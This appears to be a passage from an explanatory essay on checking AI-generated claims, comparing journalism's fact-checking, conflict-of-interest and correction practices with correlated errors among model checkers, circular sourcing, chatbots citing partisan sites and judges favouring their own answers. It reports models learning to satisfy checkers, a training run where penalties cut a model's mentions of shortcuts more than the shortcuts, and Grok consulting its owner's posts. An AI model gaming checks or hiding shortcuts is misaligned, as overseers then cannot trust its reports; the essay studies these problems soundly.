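Several people at *Der Spiegel* looked at Relotius's work, but they relied on his word or on each other. Such dependence can make a second check useless. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 (10%) are wrong, and a checker misses 20% of errors. After one check, 200 wrong claims remain. Suppose a second checker also misses 20% of errors. If its misses are independent of the first checker's, 40 wrong claims remain, or 0.4% of the total. If it misses exactly the same errors, all 200 remain, or 2%.

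Real pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both miss rates at 20%, the share is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where 0.04 is the overlap that would occur by chance and 0.16ρ is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

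The researchers tested 15 models with downloadable weights on true and false statements. They read each model's verdict both from its written answer and from probes, simple classifiers that look at the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Putting those values into the example gives:

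| Correlation between misses | False claims that both miss | Wrong claims left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.0% | 40 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 8.2% | 82 |
| 0.36 (same family) | 9.8% | 98 |
| 1 (identical) | 20.0% | 200 |

Choosing the second checker from another family removes 16 more wrong claims. Cutting both miss rates from 20% to 15% while staying within one family would remove 30. The study's own results also show little benefit from mixing families. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, against 8.9% for models from different families, and the mixed pairs did slightly worse with another type of probe. A developer choosing a second checker should therefore consider its accuracy before who made it.

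### How often models make the same mistake

Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, where random choice would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42% against an expected 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. If that pattern has held, replacing a weak checker with a strong one reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

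The models in that study are now old, but newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which model was right.

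*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the problem as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine model judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the total cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

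A different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with commercial "decision models", which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models also made nearly all the confident errors that one of these products made. The study lists several possible causes, including similar training and an overly literal reading of the instructions, but its data can't separate them.

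Some of this overlap comes from the tests rather than the models. Most checkers, human or not, get hard questions wrong, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes about its own results, in which all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 50 items across three tests. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions on which nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer and found that the test was sometimes at fault. The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust two checkers, though, because a false claim that both accept will go uncaught either way.

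People probably share fewer errors than models do, but the evidence is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The people and the models answered different questions, and forecasting is a different task from fact-checking. Still, the comparison suggests that a second human opinion is usually more useful than a second model's.

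### Checking without outside evidence

A developer could also ask a model to check its own work. Without new evidence, the model can notice when its answers conflict. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Comparing them would show that at least two were wrong, but not which one, if any, was right.

Gorbett and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no answer key. They gave models pairs of statements in which exactly one is true. In one pair, the first statement is that 61 is less than 72, and the second is that it is greater. A model that accepts both must have made a mistake. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that is right.

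Two models accepted some false claims, and the researchers counted how many of these the test would expose. For written answers, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, it exposed between 30% and 78%, depending on the data. The rest were consistent errors, which no such test can catch. For example, a model that has learned a wrong opening date for a bridge will probably give the same date every time someone asks.

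These experiments used fixed statements, not text that a model had written itself. Self-checking is probably harder, because the writer and the checker have the same training and the same gaps. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. The remedy is to get evidence from outside the text under review, a step the Associated Press skipped in 2011. An AI checker can do this by opening the cited page and searching for other pages, including ones that might contradict it.

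### Circular sourcing

Even a checker that searches the web can end up verifying a claim against a copy of that claim. On Wikipedia this can happen over several years. Suppose an editor adds to an article, without a source, that a bridge opened in 1932. A journalist in a hurry copies the date into a newspaper feature, and another editor later cites the feature for the date. The sentence now has a footnote to a reliable source that fully supports it, but the only evidence for the date is the first editor's guess.

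Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors from citing Wikipedia itself or publications that rely on it. An editor may not realise that a newspaper took a claim from Wikipedia, but the page history can help. If the claim appeared in the Wikipedia article before the newspaper printed it, the editor has reason to suspect circular sourcing.

AI companies have made such circles easier to create. Fortune (2025) reported when Grokipedia opened that many of its articles credit Wikipedia at the end, and in January 2026 the *Guardian* found ChatGPT using Grokipedia as a source. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, the model cited it on the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and on the British historian Richard Evans. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia material had also appeared in answers from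 Anthropic's Claude.

An answer about the bridge could now cite both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. The reader would see the same claim in two encyclopedias, though one may have copied it from the other. If a student then pasted the answer into a Wikipedia article, the claim would return to one of the sources cited for it.

Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* notes that GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia on several famous controversies, which suggests that it cited it mainly on obscure subjects. Errors are most likely to survive on those subjects because few independent sources exist to contradict them. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. That is a fair defence against the charge of political bias, but a broad range of sources gives no protection if they copy from one another. The *Guardian*'s tests covered only some questions and a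 model that OpenAI has since replaced, so they show that a model can cite Grokipedia, but not how often this happens.

A company could reduce the problem by counting original sources instead of websites. Before counting two pages as separate confirmation, its software could compare their wording, look for credit notices, and check whether their citations lead back to the same source. Credit notices alone aren't enough, since some of Grokipedia's copied articles lacked them. When the software can't determine where a page got its information, the assistant should treat the page as a possible copy and tell the reader that it found only one source.

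A language model's training can hide another case of circular sourcing. If the model learned the 1932 date from Wikipedia and someone uses it to check the Wikipedia article, a matching answer adds no evidence. No link or page history will reveal this, which is another reason not to accept a model's memory as a second source.

### Writers who learn what the checkers look for

Relotius knew which facts the documentation department would look up, and he got enough of those right. A language model can learn to do much the same without intending to deceive, because developers use checkers' scores in training. If a checker confirms that a quotation appears in the source but not that it supports the whole claim, training will favour answers with genuine quotations, even when they don't fully support the claim. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty reduced a model's mentions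 of taking shortcuts more than it reduced the shortcuts themselves.

The commission's main answer to this problem was to make the checks less predictable. Each week, a random number generator would pick a page of the coming issue, and the checkers would examine the story on it much more closely than usual. They would ask for notes, photographs, recordings, and the phone numbers of the people in the story and any interpreter or driver. Someone like Relotius would know that the checkers would eventually pick one of his stories.

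If a magazine printed 50 stories a week and closely checked one at random, each story would have a 2% chance of being checked. A writer with 60 stories, about as many as Relotius had, would have a 70% chance of at least one close check (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). An AI company could likewise have people check a small sample of answers by searching for evidence themselves. This wouldn't protect users whose answers nobody checked, but it would show whether the routine checker's scores were still reliable. The company would have to keep the results of the close checks out of training, because otherwise the model might learn to pass those too.

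The commission also proposed printing one story a week unchecked, so that every writer would have to work as though no one would catch their mistakes. It had heard repeatedly that the checkers' work made writers lazy. The proposal makes some sense for reporters, who have reputations to lose, but a model has none, so leaving its answers unchecked would only expose users to more errors.

Two other proposals are easier to apply to AI output. Writers would need two independent sources for every important factual claim and would have to keep a complete record of their research for at least two years. The affair also showed why such a record shouldn't come from the person being checked. Relotius convinced an editor by showing him an altered email on his own phone, but the deception failed once the company looked in the email account itself. Likewise, the software that fetches pages for a research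 agent should record which ones the agent opened, because a list the agent writes afterwards would also need to be checked.

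## Conflicts of interest: election chatbots, partisan sources and models that grade themselves

Relotius invented material, but a writer can also mislead readers using only true statements. Suppose a construction company's press officer writes the encyclopedia article on a bridge the company built. Every sentence could have a good source, yet the article could leave out the cracks that engineers found two years later. Comparing each sentence with its source won't reveal the omission, so news agencies and Wikipedia also have rules about writers' conflicts of interest.

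### Rules for reporters and rules for volunteers

The Associated Press tries to prevent conflicts before a reporter starts work. Employees who regularly write or edit business news may not own shares in any company or industry they regularly cover, so a technology writer can't hold any technology shares. Those who cover the stock markets may invest in diversified mutual funds but not in shares of individual companies. New business staff must immediately tell a manager or the personnel department about forbidden holdings. The agency can ask an employee to sell and allows a year for the sale.

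The political rules apply to all editorial staff, including those who never cover politics. Staff may not run for office, do public relations for politicians or give money to campaigns. They may not join demonstrations for a cause or publicly declare their views on contentious issues, even on a bumper sticker. They must also tell a supervisor if someone in their household is regularly involved in political causes. A spouse's investments can rule out an assignment.

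Most of this disclosure goes to managers. Readers never learn that a reporter sold shares or passed a story to a colleague, so they have to trust that the agency enforces its rules. They do learn something about sources' interests, because a story that relies on an anonymous source must describe the source's motive for giving the information, if that is relevant. The agency also labels advertising and keeps its commercial activities separate from the newsroom. But the agency itself still has a stake when it covers Google, which pays it for news, and reporters can't remove that conflict by selling their own shares.

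Wikipedia doesn't employ its volunteers and often doesn't know their names, so it can't restrict what they own. Under its conflict-of-interest guideline, editors with a stake in a subject should disclose it and propose changes on the talk page, where someone without a stake can decide whether to make them. Since 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use have required paid editors to name their employer, their client and any other relevant affiliation. The press officer could therefore name the company on the talk page, point out that the bridge opened in 1935, and link to a newspaper report of the opening.

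This depends on people identifying themselves, and some have good reason not to. In August 2015, English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts after the Orangemoody investigation, named for the first account editors identified. The people behind the accounts looked for rejected draft articles about businesses and artists. Posing as established editors, they offered to publish the articles for a fee, and in some cases later demanded monthly payments to protect them from deletion. Editors deleted 210 articles the group had created.

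Volunteers used the edit records to connect hundreds of apparently separate people, but the investigation covered only about three months, and the Wikimedia Foundation thought the scheme had probably started earlier. Blocking an account doesn't stop its owner from opening another. The rule is also hardest on honest people, because a press officer who declares a stake attracts more scrutiny than one who hides it and looks like any other volunteer.

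### Chatbots and local news with a hidden owner

Some political groups also hide their stake by running websites that look like local newspapers but promote one party's candidates or causes. American journalists call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap filler in minced beef. *Pink Slime*, a report from Columbia University's Tow Center, describes some networks with progressive ties and others with conservative ties.

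NewsGuard, a company whose journalists have rated news sites since 2018, tested how AI assistants treat such publications. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* on 25 September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. They gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Eighty-one answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. Only one of the 168 identified a cited site as partisan.

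| Chatbot | Share of answers that cited a partisan site | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

The percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which is too few for a reliable ranking. If each set were a random sample, ChatGPT's true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%, and Grok's from about 15% to 49%. Those two probably differ, but the chatbots ranked between them could easily change order in a second test.

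The 48.2% also doesn't measure how often voters encounter these sites, because the prompts involved 12 sites that the analysts had chosen. Ordinary election questions would probably lead to them less often. The finding that chatbots almost never disclosed the politics of the sites they cited is more reliable, since it depends much less on the choice of questions. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes followed.

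Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. That is 61 and 20 answers, which add up to exactly 81, so no answer cited both kinds. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. The difference may therefore reflect what was available rather than a political leaning in the chatbots. That isn't very reassuring, because it suggests a group can get into more answers by publishing more.

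In Alaska, which had a close Senate race, the web address for a site called The Alaska Independent was registered in May 2026. The Juneau Independent, an unrelated local news outlet, reported on 7 August that a group called American Independent Media was behind the site, and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind another new site, The Alaska Navigator. If a chatbot cites The Alaska Independent, a voter can see the source's name but would not learn from the citation who pays for the site. That information was in the Juneau Independent's report, published seven weeks before NewsGuard's article.

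Some sites do disclose their owners, but in places where few people look. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism, found several "local" sites, with names like The Angeleno and the Keystone Courier, that disclosed deep in their privacy policies that they were projects of Lincoln Media. An AI assistant could read the privacy policy of every news site it cites in a few seconds, which few human readers will do.

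A news site with a partisan owner can still publish true stories. The Alaska Independent could report a senator's vote accurately, and the page could fully support a chatbot's summary, but the reader would have no reason to wonder which votes the site left out.

### NewsGuard's stake in its own audit

NewsGuard sells products that address the problem it found. NewsGuard (2026) announced on 12 May that its reliability scores would appear beside the sources ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The scores appear only for people with NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month. OpenAI and Google have not built the scores into their chatbots, so most users never see them.

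In June the company also launched a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, for $6 a month. It answers only from about 12,000 sources that NewsGuard's journalists rate as reliable, and the company promises to keep sites "secretly funded by political activists" out of its answers. The election audit thus found a fault in seven rival products that NewsGuard advertises its own chatbot as avoiding. Three days after the audit appeared, *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the service was expanding.

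NewsGuard's ratings now create a second conflict. NewsGuard (2026) says it shares revenue equally with the publishers its chatbot cites, and that publishers need a NewsGuard score of at least 60 out of 100 to qualify. Some publishers also promote the chatbot to their readers and receive half the revenue from the resulting subscriptions. If one of these partners starts printing false stories, NewsGuard will have to choose between lowering the publisher's score and keeping the partnership. The chief executive of *The Atlantic*, one of the partners, praises the service in the launch announcement.

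*A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that NewsGuard also sold its ratings to advertisers and, from 2023, offered them to AI companies. The article appeared in the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative outlet, under a headline accusing NewsGuard of rating Chinese propaganda above many American news sources. The *Free Beacon* also has a stake, because it is a news publisher and NewsGuard's business is rating news publishers.

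NewsGuard's marketing gives some reason for caution. In May, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time on controversial news topics. Six weeks later, when it announced its own chatbot, it gave the figure as 35% for 11 models. The two figures may cover different periods, but the announcement doesn't explain the difference.

None of this makes the election audit wrong. Anyone with the 168 answers could count the citations and search for the word "partisan", and local reporters had independently identified the owners of the two Alaskan sites. A conflict of interest could more easily affect the results through the choice of prompts and sites, so someone else should choose them if the audit is repeated.

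A different test suggests how such a division of work might look. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. NPR then judged the answers itself, using NewsGuard's fact-checks, and found that the chatbots did surprisingly well. This result doesn't contradict the election audit, because recognising a false story is a different task from recognising a disguised owner. The test was only partly independent, since NewsGuard helped to write the questions and supplied the evidence for marking the answers.

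### Judges that rank their own answers higher

A model used as a judge can favour text that it wrote, even though it has no financial interest in the result. Researchers call this self-preference, and it matters for most of the automated tests described earlier, including tests of citations. Onweller and colleagues, for example, did not name the model that graded their 14 research agents, so readers can't tell whether it was grading its own reports.

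Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured self-preference in eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Qwen. Every model answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked. The same eight models then ranked all the answers from best to worst, without the writers' names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers calculated

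answer rank bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the bias is +2. All the judges rank the same text, so writing well does not by itself raise a model's measured bias.

The average bias was +1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. In a second experiment, the models ranked simulated patient consultations, and the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. It persisted whether or not the judges had a list of criteria. Telling them who had written each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places.

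One of the seven "outside" judges always came from the same company as the writer. If related models favour each other, that judge's rankings would have hidden part of the effect. The evidence that they do is suggestive but thin. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of image descriptions, found a positive preference in nine of 12 pairings of models built on Qwen. Twelve coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

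*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference even when judges checked answers against a set of separate criteria. The bias grew with the length of the answer in tests on medicine and programming. The study also tested a popular explanation, that the bias comes from judges preferring text they find predictable. Among only the most predictable outputs, judges still showed clear self-preference on programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means none) but hardly any on medical ones (1.03).

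### Bias, or a correct preference for better answers?

A strong model should often prefer its own answer, because its answer is often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examined this using questions with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was correct. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a right one, persisted most on questions the judge itself answered poorly.

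Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even many of these harmful choices aren't favouritism. Suppose a judge has failed a maths problem and must now choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one. It couldn't solve the problem, so it may not know which answer is right, and it will sometimes pick its own by chance. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer and asked again. They defined bias as the difference:

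bias = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

Both cases use the same better answer as the alternative. When the researchers applied this correction to reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The paper's introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty. The abstract seems to use the same number for the share found in results that remained significant, which would mean nearly the opposite. The individual results fit the introduction's version better. Across 11 of them, from tests of reading comprehension and general helpfulness, the correction reduced measured self-preference by an average of 87%.

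The helpfulness results for one family of models show a pattern that the average conceals:

| Judge (Qwen 2.5, by number of parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Bias after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges chose their own worse answers less often, but when they did, uncertainty explained less of the preference. This result comes from one model family on one test, in which a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse. Still, the commercial models that now grade other models are far more capable than any of these judges, so the finding that uncertainty explains most self-preference may not apply to them.

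Uncertainty is also a poor explanation for the medical results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. That would look like a bias of +2.5 if the other judges put the answer seventh, and −2.5 if they put it second. Models that write good answers should then appear to underrate their own work, but Ansari and colleagues found a positive bias in every judge.

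A more likely explanation is that a model relies on the same information to write and to grade. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will recommend the drug and then mark the recommendation as correct. Kim and colleagues saw this in their grader, which accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The medical study compared the judges only with one another, so it can't establish whether a model or its seven critics judged an answer more accurately.

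How a developer should fix the problem depends on its cause. If a judge recognises and favours its own style, rewording the answers before grading might help. If it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, it will still mark those mistakes as correct after rewording. Asking the judge to reason at length before grading might also help, but the evidence conflicts. The 2025 study found that this reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found little support for it after controlling for uncertainty.

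### Questions about the company that made the assistant

A company has a stake in what its assistant says about the company. The best-known examples involve Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In July, users who asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict saw it search for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had tried to work out what its company might think, and changed the instructions.

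These incidents involve one company and came to light because users could see the instructions and the searches, so they can't show how often assistants in general favour their makers. Researchers could test this better by using the design of the medical study. They could ask several assistants the same question about, say, a lawsuit against OpenAI, remove the assistants' names from the answers, and have people compare ChatGPT's answer with the others. They would then repeat the test with a question about each of the other companies.

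Advertising would add a conflict of interest that varies by question. The Associated Press's rule would require a label on an advertisement beside an answer. But if the answer itself recommended an advertiser's mattress, that label wouldn't tell the reader whether the payment had influenced the recommendation.

### Disclosure, recusal and outside review

Editors have three main ways to deal with a stake. Someone can disclose it to the people who rely on the work. The person who has it can step aside, which lawyers call recusal. Or someone without a stake can review the result. For AI output these mean different things, depending on who has the stake:

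| Who has the stake | Disclosure | Recusal | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cited source | The answer names the owner or funder beside the link | The assistant doesn't rely on the site for claims about candidates its owner supports or opposes | The assistant looks for the same claim in a source without ties to either campaign |
| A model judge | The published results name the judge and its maker | The judge doesn't grade models from its own company | People check a sample of its verdicts against evidence |
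| An AI company | The answer mentions that the company made the assistant or takes money from the business in question | Someone outside the company rules on complaints about answers that concern it | Independent researchers test the answers and publish the results |

The obvious first step for cited sources is to disclose who owns them. Disclosure would have helped the reader in 80 of the 81 answers that cited a partisan site, and would have added only a few words to each. The company would need a record of who owns which site, which it could build from local reporting and the sites' own privacy policies. If nobody knows the owner, the assistant should say so. Recusal, or not citing partisan sites at all, goes too far as a general rule, since a partisan site may be the only one to have published a genuine document.

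Disclosure helps much less when the judge is a model. Naming the judge helps people who read the results, but telling the judge whose text it was grading barely changed its rankings in the medical study. Telling it could even do harm, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling text as the judge's own or another's biases the verdict in both directions.

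Recusal is easier for a model than for a person, because a developer can choose another judge. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from different companies. If one of four judges favours its own answer by 1.22 places, the panel's average moves by only about 0.3 places. Excluding that judge when the panel grades its own company's answers would remove the favour. The remaining judges may still make the same errors, as models from different companies often do, so people should compare some verdicts with the sources.

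A company cannot recuse itself from questions about itself, because people will keep asking ChatGPT about OpenAI. Outside review is more practical, and there may soon be some, since six US companies have agreed to hire external auditors.

Auditing a company's controls is different from checking its chatbot's answers. An auditor might confirm that the company has a safety team, that the team runs its tests on schedule and that managers read the results. The company could pass on every point while its chatbot kept citing The Alaska Independent without mentioning who was behind it. To find that out, someone would have to ask the chatbot about the Senate race, open the links and look up who owns the sites. The companies will choose the auditors, and presumably pay them, so the auditors should disclose what else they sell to those companies.

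## Associated Press corrections and the problem of reaching everyone who saw the error

When an error gets past every check, the publisher has to reach people who have already read it. A newspaper can print a correction and hope the same readers see it. A news agency has a harder job because other companies publish its stories. An AI company delivers its answers one at a time, often to people who will never ask about the subject again.

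### The agency's procedure

The Associated Press requires staff who notice or suspect a serious error, in their own work or a colleague's, to tell a supervising editor as soon as possible. Before a correction goes out, editors try to contact the person who made the mistake and that person's supervisor.

When a fact was wrong, the notice must use the word "correction", not "clarifies", "fixes", "recasts" or "minor edits". The wording matters more to an agency than to a single newspaper. An editor in Ohio who sees "clarifies" on an update could reasonably leave the old version up, because the word implies that it was right but unclear.

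The agency tells subscribers' editors about the correction through editor's notes, data attached to the story, and advisories to television newsrooms. For readers, it adds a note at the bottom of the story or on the incorrect graphic or photo caption. If the error dates from a previous day, the agency also asks subscribers that used the wrong information to run the correction. In live broadcasts, staff correct the error in the same newscast if they can.

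If a story gives the wrong opening year for a bridge but is otherwise accurate, it needs only a correction. A kill notice, like the one for the General Electric story, is for a story that a correction can't fix.

On social media, an organisation controls its own post but not what other people have done with it. The Online News Association's *Corrections* compares two cases from February 2014. The *Washington Post* tweeted the wrong vote count for a farm bill, then deleted the tweet and posted a labelled correction with a picture of the original. The Associated Press misspelled a name and posted a correction, but left the first tweet up because it generally preferred not to "rewrite history". Leaving a tweet up preserves the record, but the *Post*'s method also does this, through the picture, and the deletion stops people from sharing the error further.

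### A journalist wrongly reported dead

On 20 July 2017 the Associated Press ran a story about the unsolved murder of Pavel Sheremet, a journalist killed in a car bombing the year before. The agency also wrongly reported in the story that attackers had beaten another Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, to death that June. He had survived the beating. Six days later the agency issued a correction that gave the date of the story, the false statement and the true one.

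Poynter (2018), an American non-profit institute that supports journalism, followed up on the error the next March. The agency's website had the correct version, but many other sites, including the *Seattle Times*, the *Providence Journal*, ABC News and Fox News, still had the original, which wrongly reported that Volovodyuk was dead.

Subscribers paste agency stories into their own publishing systems and can edit them there, so a change to the original doesn't alter their copies. John Daniszewski, the agency's editor for standards, told Poynter that the agency must issue corrections promptly and that subscribers are responsible for passing them on. That division of labour suited print, where readers soon threw the paper away. On the web, the old page stays up and people can find it through search for years.

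Volovodyuk's case was not unusual. Poynter counted 149 corrections on the agency's site between 20 January and 19 February 2018, and found uncorrected versions of more than half of those stories still online elsewhere. Withdrawing a story may work no better. In 2013 Reuters published a story about the kidnapping of an Eritrean Olympian's relative, based on a single tweet from an unverified account. When Poynter asked about the story, which was still on Reuters' website, editors decided it didn't meet their sourcing standards and removed it, but a copy remained on a Yahoo site.

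Poynter proposes that subscribers embed agency stories the way they embed a YouTube video, so that a change to the original would change every copy. Subscribers would be unable to edit the stories, and print editions would not benefit. A milder version, which Poynter calls a "partial embed", would leave the text with the subscriber but add a snippet of code that contacts a central server and displays a notice if the agency has corrected the story. The notice would reach anyone who opened the page after the correction, but not someone who had read the story earlier and never returned to it.

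### What a low correction rate shows

The Associated Press published about 2,000 stories a day, according to its 2016 annual report, which makes roughly 62,000 in the 31 days that Poynter examined. The 149 corrections therefore amount to about 0.24%, or one story in 416. Poynter concluded that far less than 1% of the stories "required corrections", but the count shows only how many received one. The two are related as follows:

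correction rate = (share of stories with an error) × (share of those stories that get a correction)

Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, measured how often newspapers correct their errors. His researchers clipped locally produced stories from ten American dailies, including the *Philadelphia Inquirer* and the *Detroit Free Press*, Slate reported in 2007. According to The Wilson Quarterly, they sent accuracy questionnaires to major sources named in 3,600 articles, and about 70% replied. The respondents found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9%, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2%. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) quotes Maier as calling published corrections the "tip of the iceberg".

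One reason is that few people complain. In Maier's earlier study of the *News & Observer*, only 1% of the 262 sources who had found mistakes said they had contacted the paper, according to WNYC Studios. Some didn't know whom to speak to. Complaints also rarely led to corrections. In the ten-newspaper study, 130 sources asked for one, and the papers published four.

The researchers relied on the sources to identify errors, and some of the 130 may have objected to facts that were accurate but unwelcome. Many of the errors were probably small, and Maier doubted that newspapers could or should correct every error. Still, the correction rate would be far below 100% unless a great many of the complaints were mistaken.

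If 0.24% of an agency's stories receive a correction, the share that contain an error depends entirely on how many errors go uncorrected:

| Share of flawed stories that get a correction | Implied share of stories with an error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 0.48% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 1.9% (Maier's newspapers) | 12.7% |

The last row is not an estimate for the Associated Press, because Maier studied local stories at other organisations about a decade earlier, and editors at hundreds of subscribers read an agency's work, some of whom will notice errors. But the correction count is consistent with any of these rows. An AI company that counted only the errors its users reported would have the same problem, since reports could fall because the model had improved or because users had stopped reporting errors.

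### One false answer and five ways to correct it

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal history of this kind, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer got the number and sex of his children right, as well as his home town. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes the case; noyb is an Austrian privacy group that filed a complaint on his behalf. Five kinds of correction are possible for an answer like this:

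| Correction | What it repairs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the page behind the answer | Later answers that draw on that page | Copies of the page, the model's memory, and claims that came from no page |
| Block or override the answer | Later answers that the filter recognises | Rewordings that get past the filter, and whatever in the model produced the claim |
| Edit the model's parameters | Later answers about that one fact, if the edit works | Related facts, and other models with the same error |
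| Retrain without the false text | Future models | The model now in use, and inventions with no false text behind them |
| Notify users who received it | What those users believe | The next person who asks |

Fixing a source page would not have helped Holmen, because apparently no page accused him. Jansen notes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that such a hallucination is new content, not a copy of something false in the training data.

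Even when a false claim does come from a page, a correction there works only if the AI system uses it. Scientific journals retract seriously flawed papers but normally leave them online with a label, so these papers can be used to test whether AI systems register corrections. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other known problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers also asked repeatedly whether 61 claims from the retracted papers were true, and about two-thirds of the answers were positive.

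Current assistants are much stronger and can search the web, so these rates are out of date. The problem is also fairly easy to solve for papers that an assistant cites, because software can check each one against a public database of retractions before the answer appears. That check misses claims that the model learned from a retracted paper and repeats without a citation.

ChatGPT stopped falsely describing Holmen as a murderer because it began searching the web when users asked who someone was. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version it had since improved with search. The company now also uses search for correction requests, and can nudge the model to look for current public information about the person who complained, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). But search is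 not always active, as the Office notes in its full report, and an answer given without it still comes from the model's parameters.

### Blocking, editing and retraining

OpenAI's older method was to block information. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who asked the company to correct or erase it. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it could not correct the date, or block it without blocking everything else about the person. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner behind noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

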